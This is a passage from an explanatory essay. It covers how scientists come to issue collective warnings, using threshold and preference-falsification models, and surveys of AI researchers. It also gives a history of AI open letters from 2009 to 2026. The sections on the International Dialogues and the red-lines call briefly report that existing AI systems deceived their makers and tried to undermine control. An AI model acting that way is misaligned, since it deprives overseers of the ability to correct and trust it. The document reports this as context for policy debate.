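Participants at the 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research showed it to be safe. By April of that year, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed it. Conferences followed in Paris and Manchester, and the US National Academies held a workshop in September. The public paid little attention. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago, had expected an outcry and told Zadeh she was shocked when none came.

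A bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for clear "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible, according to United Nations University. Several American funders, including the Sloan Foundation, said they would not fund work towards mirror life. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

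Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, told Zadeh that a real halt needs "something with teeth", and that funders and publishers are best placed to provide it. The US funding ban of July 2026, which covers mirror organisms, provides that enforcement for federally funded research.

Many of these reports do not independently confirm the danger. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund requested the National Academies workshop and staffs the policy group described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. Two of that group's four chairs signed the 2024 warning. Glickstein and four co-authors wrote *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) for the research institute RAND, which funded it with its own money, but one of the co-authors had also signed the warning. The guide repeats the estimate that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten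 to thirty years.

### Why this warning came so early

It helped that very few people were trying to make mirror bacteria, because the organisers could talk to the leading ones directly. Several signed. The two signatories who wrote in Think Global Health said that, as far as they knew, all work with that goal had stopped. The scientists who issued the 2015 statements on embryos could never have reached everyone able to use CRISPR. But a small field doesn't guarantee agreement, as Leo Szilard found in 1939 when scientists at one laboratory in Paris refused to join his secrecy plan.

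Most people who signed the mirror life warning gave up little by doing so. Nobody was selling mirror bacteria, and the warning exempted the molecules that companies might want to sell. Looking back on 1975, Berg thought that Asilomar had worked because it finished before "an entrenched, intransigent, and chronic opposition developed", and that economic interests would make it harder to repeat. The ribosome dispute supports his view, since agreement is weakest where people have careers and possible drugs at stake. Adamala and Glass gave up something they had wanted to build, but it was a long-term goal.

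Specialists could also check the mechanism behind the mirror-life warning one step at a time, without waiting for a mirror bacterium to exist. An immunologist could examine the claim about receptors, and an ecologist the claim about predators. Such an argument doesn't guarantee support, as the CFC warning of 1974 showed. With embryo editing, experts could check whether CRISPR cut in the wrong places, but no laboratory result could settle whether it was right to alter people's descendants.

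These conditions made it easier for scientists to agree early, but they don't prove that the fear is justified, and they may not last. If somebody builds a mirror ribosome and it produces profitable drugs, many more people will work on research close to mirror life, and they will have much more to lose by stopping.

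## How private worry becomes a public statement

Robert Pollack and Joseph Sambrook never sent their 1971 letter about gene splicing, and the American scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans never told the public. Such silence sometimes comes from doubt, or from the scientific reticence that James Hansen complained about. But even scientists who are sure of the danger may say nothing, because speaking alone is risky and speaking as a group is much safer, and no group forms if everyone waits for one.

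### Granovetter's crowd

The best-known model of how people wait for others to act first comes from sociology. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses a riot as its main example, but the model is also meant to cover strikes, voting and any other yes-or-no choice whose downsides depend on how many people have already made it. Applied to scientists, the model gives each person a *speaking threshold*, the number of colleagues who must speak before that person will.

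Scientists who all privately think their field is dangerous may differ in how many colleagues must speak out before they will. Suppose that in a group of 100, one scientist has a threshold of 0 and will speak even if nobody else does, another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person speaks, which is enough for the person with threshold 1. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 have spoken. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first person would speak, because everyone else would need to hear from at least two others. The two groups are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a united profession and the second as a sensible profession with one unreasonable dissenter.

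The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share that has spoken by step t. Then

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the altered group, 1% have spoken after the first step, and only 1% have a threshold of 1% or lower, so nobody joins.

Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. At most about six people in 100 act when the thresholds are bunched fairly closely around that average, but nearly all do once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. A field can therefore become far more outspoken without its average member becoming braver or more worried.

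Chance also affects how many people speak out. Suppose groups of 100 form at random from a large population in which every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. About 37% of the groups will contain nobody willing to speak first, and another 14% will contain one such person but nobody willing to speak second. So just over half of the groups will produce one speaker or none.

Triggers are harder to identify because a warning also needs someone willing to propose it. Herbert Boyer's result is still the best explanation for why biologists issued a warning at the Gordon Conference in 1973 and not in Basel the year before, but Basel may also have lacked anyone willing to propose one.

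An obvious weakness of the model is that nobody can observe thresholds beforehand, so one can always invent a set that fits what happened. The model also exaggerates how fragile a movement is. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the result less sensitive to small changes in the group. For example, if a person with a threshold of 2 occasionally speaks after hearing only one colleague, the chain of people speaking out can resume in the altered group.

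People also give some colleagues more weight than others. Granovetter gives the example of someone who will act once half of a crowd of 100 has acted. So far 48 people have, including 15 of this person's 20 friends in the crowd. But the person counts each friend twice, so it seems to them that 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, have acted, and they join. This helps to explain why organisers of scientific letters usually begin with people they know.

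### Hidden opinions and common knowledge

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) asked why revolutions surprise almost everyone and yet seem inevitable afterwards. His explanation was *preference falsification*, which means publicly supporting something one privately opposes. In Kuran's model, a person with private view x who publicly takes position y gets a benefit of R(y) + N(y|x). R is the reputational reward for the position, which grows with the number of people who already hold it in public. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as y moves away from x. When the opposition looks weak, R outweighs N for most people, and they keep hiding their views. A small event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can then lead a few more people to join it publicly, which leads others to do the same.

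In September 1977, the CIA judged Iran to be stable. The Shah fled sixteen months later, and writers then found many deep causes for his fall. Famous warning letters are easy to explain in the same way, because once hundreds of scientists have said they were worried, almost any recent event can seem enough to have triggered the letter.

Scientists differ from Kuran's citizens in two ways. They seldom have to praise the research they fear, because they can usually say nothing, which compromises their integrity less. In a small field, they can also expect their own public position to affect the outcome, as David Relman could with his opinion on mirror life. Kuran assumes that one person's position has too little effect to influence that person's choice, which is reasonable for a country of millions but not for a field of fifty people.

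Even if everyone in a field is worried and has guessed that the others are too, they may still not act. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Chwe (2015), in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, explains that people deciding whether to join a rally need to know that others have heard about it and that those others also expect people to join them. In a Mexican village, a radio drama against domestic violence had no significant effect on people who heard it at home on a CD player, but it changed attitudes when it played over the village loudspeaker.

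*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* describes an experiment in which participants could work alone for a certain profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they got only if the partner made the same choice. More of them chose to work together when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs than when a messenger told both partners, although both partners had the same facts in each case.

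A published survey of a worried field shows researchers that many colleagues agree with them, but not which ones or whether they would say so under their own names. An open letter also shows who agrees and that they are willing to say so publicly. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination.

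### Pledges that depend on other people

People can also get around the problem by promising to act only if enough others do. Chwe describes Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault that was then in development. It would hold a person's evidence and forward it to the authorities only if somebody else reported the same attacker, so nobody would have to be the only accuser.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted in May 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, proposes something similar for AI companies. Employees would promise to stop improving AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each leading company made the same promise. The proposal leaves both numbers open and suggests first surveying employees about what they would accept. Names would stay confidential until enough people had signed, while a public website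 would show the number of pledges from each company without naming it. A person could keep the promise by taking leave, walking out, or coming to work and doing only safety research. The author took the idea partly from the mirror life warning.

In theory, a conditional pledge could get everyone in the altered group of 100 to speak, where only one person did before. If all 100 agreed to speak at the same moment, each would have 99 companions, enough for even the most cautious. They were stuck because they had to speak one after another, and the pledge removes that requirement without changing anyone's opinion or courage.

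The pledge has several practical problems. The list of companies includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose employees may face more government scrutiny and worse penalties than losing a job. Because every company must reach the minimum, reluctance at any one of them would release employees at all the others from the pledge, much as Frédéric Joliot's refusal in Paris ended Leo Szilard's secrecy plan in 1939. The author also concedes that there is no risk-free way to check that someone works at a company. And nothing would force people to walk out once every company reached the minimum, though breaking their promise would be embarrassing after their names became public.

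One reader objected that a strike by researchers would not slow progress much if progress depends mainly on computing power and data. The author replied that companies still need their researchers but may not always. If so, such a pledge loses force as AI takes over more of the work, which is what its signatories would worry about most.

### What keeps scientists quiet

Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to need more colleagues on strike before they joined than tenured teachers would, because they have more to lose. Secrecy also raises this threshold for scientists, because they face the threat of punishment and can't easily learn what their colleagues think, as happened when the Manhattan Project restricted communication between groups.

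Robert Oppenheimer's case showed that even private advice could be dangerous. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance. Most of the charges concerned his past links with communists, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, on which the commission had asked his opinion in 1949, and had discouraged others from working on it after President Truman approved it. After a hearing in April and May 1954, a board of three found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. In June the commissioners agreed by four votes to one. They cited his character and associations, not his views on the bomb, but the case had already shown government physicists that their official advice could be used against them.

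It is hard to say how many people the Oppenheimer case silenced. Later appeals against nuclear tests came mostly from scientists who did not need a security clearance. Fear may have kept the others quiet, but scientists who stayed in weapons work may also have had fewer objections to it. Colleagues as well as governments could punish a scientist. Many physicists shunned Edward Teller for years because he had testified against Oppenheimer.

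Linus Pauling needed no clearance, but the government could put pressure on him in other ways. The State Department refused him a passport in 1952. In June 1960, two and a half years after he took his petition to the United Nations, a Senate subcommittee on internal security summoned him to explain how he had collected so many signatures. Pauling was willing to identify the signatories, but he refused to name the people who had helped him collect signatures because he expected reprisals against them. He refused again in October and risked prison for contempt, but the senators let the matter drop. The helpers mattered more than the signatories, because a petition can lose a few hundred signatures but can't do without the few people who are willing to write to their colleagues first.

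AI companies can use contracts to discourage employees from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who would not sign, said this equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

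Less than three weeks later, on 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The dispute over the contracts probably explains the timing. The signatories wrote that AI could pose risks as serious as human extinction, but their demands concerned employees' freedom to speak about the risks. They asked companies not to use contracts to prevent criticism about risk, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because these cover illegal conduct, and few laws yet applied to the risks that concerned them. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

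In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. That September California passed a law that forbids developers of the most advanced AI to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger to managers or government authorities. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, and it would do little for an engineer who signs an open letter. No law can easily stop a company from passing over someone who speaks out for promotion.

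Immigration rules make speaking out riskier for some researchers than for others. The LessWrong proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated in other countries, mostly China and India. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents, but someone on an H-1B work visa who loses their job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. Two equally worried employees can therefore have very different thresholds for speaking publicly.

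### What helps them speak

An organiser can spare people from having to sign first in public. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on *Pacing the Frontier* the day it appeared, when it already had more than 1,100 signatures. The organisers must have collected these before publication, so the public never saw a version with only a few names. Pauling's helpers collected signatures in a similar way, by post.

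Senior signatories also make it safer for others to sign. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which made it hard for the company to dismiss a junior employee for agreeing with him. Leaders can have the same effect without signing. During the wave of statements in September 2026, Paul Christiano said as he joined OpenAI's board that he shared fears about AI rapidly improving itself, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). But senior people can also keep others quiet, as Oppenheimer did at Los Alamos during the fight over the May-Johnson bill.

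A short text gives people less to disagree with. Suppose a letter makes five separate claims and each scientist has an 80% chance of accepting any one of them. If the claims are unrelated, only about a third will accept all five. *Pacing the Frontier* has a few short paragraphs and a single request, for tools that would make it possible to slow AI development. Some signatories wanted much more. Leo Gao of OpenAI told the public that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", Axios reported. Because the text is so short, readers learn only what its most cautious signatory was willing to say.

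These advantages partly explain why 1,171 AI employees signed a letter in 2026, when 13 had signed one in 2024. The later letter was also less awkward to sign because it addressed the US government, whereas the earlier one criticised the signatories' own employers. Researchers may also have become more worried, but the number of signatures can't show how much.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

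Surveys come closer to private opinion, because they usually let people answer anonymously. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about topics including military work. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran a much-quoted survey of researchers who had published at six leading conferences, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024). A University College London team then ran what it believes is the largest survey of AI researchers so far (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*; RAI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed a much smaller group at length (2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). Sandle reported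 another survey last month (2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

| Survey | Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Autumn 2019 | 524 authors from two leading conferences | Do you support or oppose other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons? | 58% strongly opposed |
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading conferences | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | Half said 5% or more |
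| O'Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | More than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits | Interviews of 40 to 60 minutes about AI that automates AI research | 20 called this one of the most severe and urgent AI risks |
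| Sandle | Reported 7 November 2026 | AI researchers | Views on slowing or stopping frontier AI development | More than half favoured slowing or stopping |

The same person could have given both the 2023 and 2024 answers, even though the results look contradictory. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity may still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI-enabled disinformation. The London survey counted only people's greatest worry, in their own words, whereas the 2023 survey asked everyone to estimate the probability of extinction, and most people hesitate to answer zero.

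Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in a 2023 AI survey because he thought many of the questions assumed an "existential-risk perspective". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he was one of about 20,000 people invited. Only around one in seven answered. If others refused for Dietterich's reason, the results overstate the field's alarm. But some worried people may also have ignored the email because they were busy, and nobody knows which group was larger.

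Small changes in wording also affect survey answers. In 2023, some respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment for any reason, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI. Their median was 10%, although the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. These figures show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they measure its size poorly. In an earlier survey, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe "on the level of all-out nuclear war". Some of those who disagreed said they would have accepted milder wording, according to IFLScience's *A third of AI researchers think AI could cause catastrophic outcomes*.

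These findings depend largely on who was asked. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers. Many had written about self-improving AI or attended workshops on it, and earlier participants had recommended others, so it is not surprising that most of the 25 who accepted took the subject seriously. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 AI risk experts, who considered AI a severe threat to national security and the financial sector. Specialists in a risk know more about it than other people do, but they also chose to study it because they thought it important. The majority that Sandle reports is also hard to interpret without knowing whom it represents, and people may want to slow AI because of jobs or energy use rather than fear of extinction.

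The London team draws the opposite conclusion to Kuran's. It thinks public debate makes AI researchers seem more frightened than they are, because "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the rest (first results, quoted in Tech Brew, 2025). That is a fair reading of the field as a whole in 2024, but the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work at the few companies that build the most advanced systems, and most published AI researchers don't. Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than researchers at those companies. It may therefore be true both that AI researchers in general are less alarmed than the open letters suggest and that company employees are more alarmed than they admit. Testing this would require a confidential survey of the employees, which the LessWrong proposal recommends as its first step.

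The 2019 survey covers a subject on which private and public opinion agreed. AI researchers had been signing open letters against autonomous weapons since 2015, and few lost anything by signing because few built weapons. The people with the most to lose by speaking out about self-improving AI are also the best informed, and the public may hear less from them. Seventeen of Field's 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Fewer people would then know what the systems can do, and nearly all of them would be employees bound by confidentiality agreements.

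## AI warnings before serious incidents, 2009 to June 2026

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers wanted to reassure the public that machines were unlikely to escape human control. By 2025 some of the field's best-known figures were asking governments to ban the most powerful systems. More than a dozen joint statements show this change, nearly all issued before AI had caused a large disaster.

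### From reassurance to research

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008. It met at Asilomar in February 2009, partly in tribute to the molecular biologists who met there in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) stressed that the biologists had met during a moratorium, after a burst of progress, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress disappointing.

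The panel doubted that computers would start designing ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. Its view was closer to reassurance than to a collective warning. Some panelists thought the urgency came from non-experts, and the report mentions a book and forthcoming film about the "singularity", a point at which AI transforms the world. The panel took nearer dangers more seriously. It thought criminals or hostile governments might one day use AI to make malware that learns about its victims, and recommended research on defences before that happened. The panel also led to a long-term study of AI's effects, as Horvitz explained in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

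Five years later, many researchers had changed their minds about the pace of progress. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman, the panel's co-chair, attributed this mainly to computers beginning to see and hear. Researchers could now combine perception with older planning and reasoning methods, which had needed someone to supply the information that perception now provided. Selman added that few people had foreseen the success of neural networks.

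In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico and then released an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) dates the letter to 11 January and reports over 70 initial signatories, including the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of neural networks, as signatories.

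The signatories asked for research to make AI do what people want. They mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not catastrophe, so people who disagreed about the dangers could still sign. The conference explains the timing, and the advances Selman described help explain why so many leading researchers were receptive. Four days later, Elon Musk promised $10 million for such research, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

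### Weapons and principles

Selman thought the 1975 conference was a poor model for AI. Gene splicing had threatened the researchers themselves, and containing the experiments reduced the risk. AI researchers could perhaps agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but it would be much harder to restrict the technology behind them, such as face recognition or the software that drives cars.

Many of them did call for such a ban in July 2015, in a letter that FLI presented at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,000 people had signed, including LeCun and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. They wanted to prohibit offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. They argued that such weapons would be feasible within years and cheap enough to start a global arms race. They also feared a public backlash against AI in general. No attack had prompted the letter, which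 was again timed to a conference. It did not produce a treaty, and governments were still discussing the subject in 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

FLI held another conference at Asilomar in January 2017, ten months after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. The participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them, and more than 1,000 AI researchers signed. One principle was that self-improving AI, which the 2009 panel had thought unlikely, should be strictly controlled. Another was that advanced AI should be planned for in proportion to its importance. There was no way to enforce the principles, and six years later FLI complained that this planning was "not happening".

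### The call for a six-month pause

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated its next letter 22 March and publicised it a week later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (FLI, 2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 initial signatories, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bengio also signed, and the total later passed 31,000.

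Their stated reason was an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. They listed propaganda, job losses and the loss of control over civilisation as possible results. They also argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies, citing gain-of-function research and changes to inherited human DNA. These were weak precedents, because the American gain-of-function pause covered only government funding and He Jiankui had edited embryos despite the appeals against it. *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), an FLI newsletter, also presented the physicists' warnings, the Franck Report and Szilard's petition, as relevant again.

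GPT-4 is the most obvious trigger for the March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which called for a pause in training more powerful systems. The letter cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, so the organisers must have finished the text after the model's release. OpenAI's earlier models had not led to a similar letter, although in 2019 the company initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

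The organisers may have begun gathering names before GPT-4 came out, which complicates this explanation. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before publication, and GPT-4 came out only 15 days before the letter. If so, the trigger was ChatGPT and the commercial race that followed, and GPT-4 only provided the letter's threshold for which systems to pause. Microsoft's chief executive had announced that "a race starts today" when the company added a chatbot to its search engine in February 2023.

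Under either explanation, new products rather than an injury determined the letter's date. Struckman and Kupiec mention a Belgian man who killed himself after talking to a chatbot, but newspapers did not report his death until the last days of March, after the date on the letter.

### What the pause signatories wanted

Struckman and Kupiec, who were students at MIT, emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter. A long text may deter some people, but others will evidently sign one they disagree with.

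The signatories interviewed signed to get attention, some from regulators and others from the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, because a company that slows down alone falls behind. Most worried more about disinformation, fraud, unemployment and the power of a few companies than about an apocalypse, which they did not expect. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and that people should deal with the dangers already present.

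People who answer such an email may differ from those who ignore it, so the study can't show what most signatories thought. But it does show that a signature is weak evidence of what the signer wanted. A newspaper could accurately report that more than 1,000 people had asked for a pause, even though many of them wanted a public debate.

Phillip Isola of MIT said many people in technology believe that "you need the first catastrophe to regulate it", because consequences are so hard to predict. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, thought this attitude was dangerous for AI. He said programmers usually release something, see what goes wrong and fix it, but with AI there may come a point where "you only have one shot".

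The pause the letter called for did not happen. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Benjamin Kuipers, a signatory at the University of Michigan, had thought a pause unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. The letter did get the attention its signatories wanted, making AI risk a mainstream news story.

### Hinton and the one-sentence statement

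On 1 May 2023 Hinton, then 75, announced that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had long thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer believed this.

Hinton had spent years trying to make computers learn more as brains do, because he assumed brains learned better. He said large language models had made him doubt this. They held far more knowledge than any one person, with roughly a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. People also have to teach one another slowly, through words, whereas thousands of identical copies of a digital model can each be trained on different material and then combine what they have learned by averaging the changes to the numbers that store it.

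Hinton changed his mind because of AI's new abilities and an argument about why they would keep growing, not because of an accident. He had not signed the pause letter, and he told the *New York Times* that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned.

On 30 May 2023, Bengio signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists him among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Unlike the pause letter, this was clearly an own-field warning, because the heads of leading AI companies said that their own technology might cause human extinction.

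No accident had prompted the statement. Google had released a new language model, PaLM 2, on 10 May, but neither the statement nor its press release mentions it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the organisers wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, which they said was difficult. Hinton's resignation and the publicity for the pause letter had probably made it easier already. The statement also asked for no particular action. That helps to explain why the three chief executives signed it when they had not signed the March letter, which would have required them to stop work.

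Five months later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The scientists' statements had helped make such language acceptable, but governments were also reacting to ChatGPT, so the statements' influence is hard to judge.

### The critics

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors rejected the pause letter, although its organisers had cited their paper on the dangers of language models. They argued that the letter focused on imaginary digital minds and neglected the people AI was already hurting, such as badly paid data labellers and artists whose work AI companies had taken without consent.

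FLI's letter mentioned propaganda and jobs, and asked for watermarks on AI-generated material and legal liability for harm. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the organisers did not want to stop AI research in general. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said society should deal with present harms and also prepare for worse ones. He gave the example of pandemics, which he said hardly anybody had been thinking about before COVID-19.

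Later evidence suggests that the warnings did not crowd out the public's other concerns. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Competition for money and official attention is a more plausible worry. Wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to make elite institutions take existential risk seriously.

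Other critics thought the warnings served the companies. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that exaggerating what AI could do helped the firms that sold it. Musk had founded an AI company that March, and a ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have let OpenAI's rivals catch up. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models, a rule that large companies could afford more easily than small ones. These are good reasons to distrust the executives' motives, but they apply much less to Hinton, who had quit his job to speak, or to university professors such as Bengio and Stuart Russell.

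LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said he had not signed the pause letter because he disagreed with its premise. He had signed both letters in 2015, but the first was only a call for research and the second was about weapons. He argued that language models did not understand the physical world and could not plan, and that nobody could make human-level AI safe before knowing how to build it. Progress since 2023 has been much faster than his argument suggested, which leaves less time to settle whether people will lose control of such systems.

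### Scientists from rival states

Fear of a foreign rival drove nuclear physicists into secrecy, but Chinese and Western AI scientists have issued warnings together since October 2023. That month, Bengio, Russell, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing held the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, just before the Bletchley summit. The group's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes the first four meetings.

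| Meeting | What the participants asked for |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and regulation to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Bans on AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | International plans for emergencies, proof of safety from developers, and research on how to check it |
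| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety tests before and after release, and limits on AI behaviour that other countries can verify |

The organisers plan these meetings in advance, so no single event triggers them, but the stated reasons have changed with the evidence. In Beijing the participants wrote that AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", according to Silicon UK, and recalled how scientists had cooperated during the Cold War. In Shanghai they said that some existing systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' attempts to control them. Researchers had observed this behaviour, but it had not yet caused a disaster.

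Most participants were academics or policy experts, but the Beijing signatories included the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that such talks can make AI safety less political. The talks also gave scientists access to senior Chinese officials, who the organisers say were enthusiastic about the Beijing proposals. The US and Chinese governments have since agreed that AI should not control the launch of nuclear weapons, but it is unclear whether the scientists influenced that agreement.

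### Red lines and superintelligence

On 22 September 2025, during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly, more than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures asked governments to agree on *red lines*, or limits on what people may build or use AI to do. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* now has over 300 signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, former heads of state, and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Like the scientists in Shanghai, the signatories pointed to deceptive behaviour in existing systems. One organiser, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, said that the goal was "not to react after a major incident occurs", as quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025).

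The call's timing had more to do with the UN meeting than with any new finding. The organisers left the hardest part, choosing the red lines, to diplomats, which made the call easier to sign. They wanted an agreement in operation, with means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two days after the launch, President Trump's science adviser told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies.

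A month later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) went much further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that is far better than people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The stated reason was that leading companies were openly trying to build such systems within a decade. Hinton, Bengio and researchers from the major companies signed, as did Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and President Obama's former national security adviser, Susan Rice. FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports almost 65,000 signatures by the end of the month.

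No single event explains why the statement appeared on 22 October. Its signatories described its demand differently. One wrote in Asia Times that it was an "unequivocal call for a global ban", while Russell said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions are defensible because nobody knows how long meeting the two conditions would take.

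FLI released a poll with the statement, in which 64% opposed building superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, FLI's press release, says only that 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The 64% figure is more relevant because people who want regulation can still want superintelligence.

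### The Pro-Human declaration

By early 2026 AI safety advocates were turning from elite institutions to the public. In January FLI brought about 90 people to a secret meeting at a New Orleans hotel without their knowing who else was coming, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The guests included church leaders, trade unionists, progressive organisers and supporters of President Trump.

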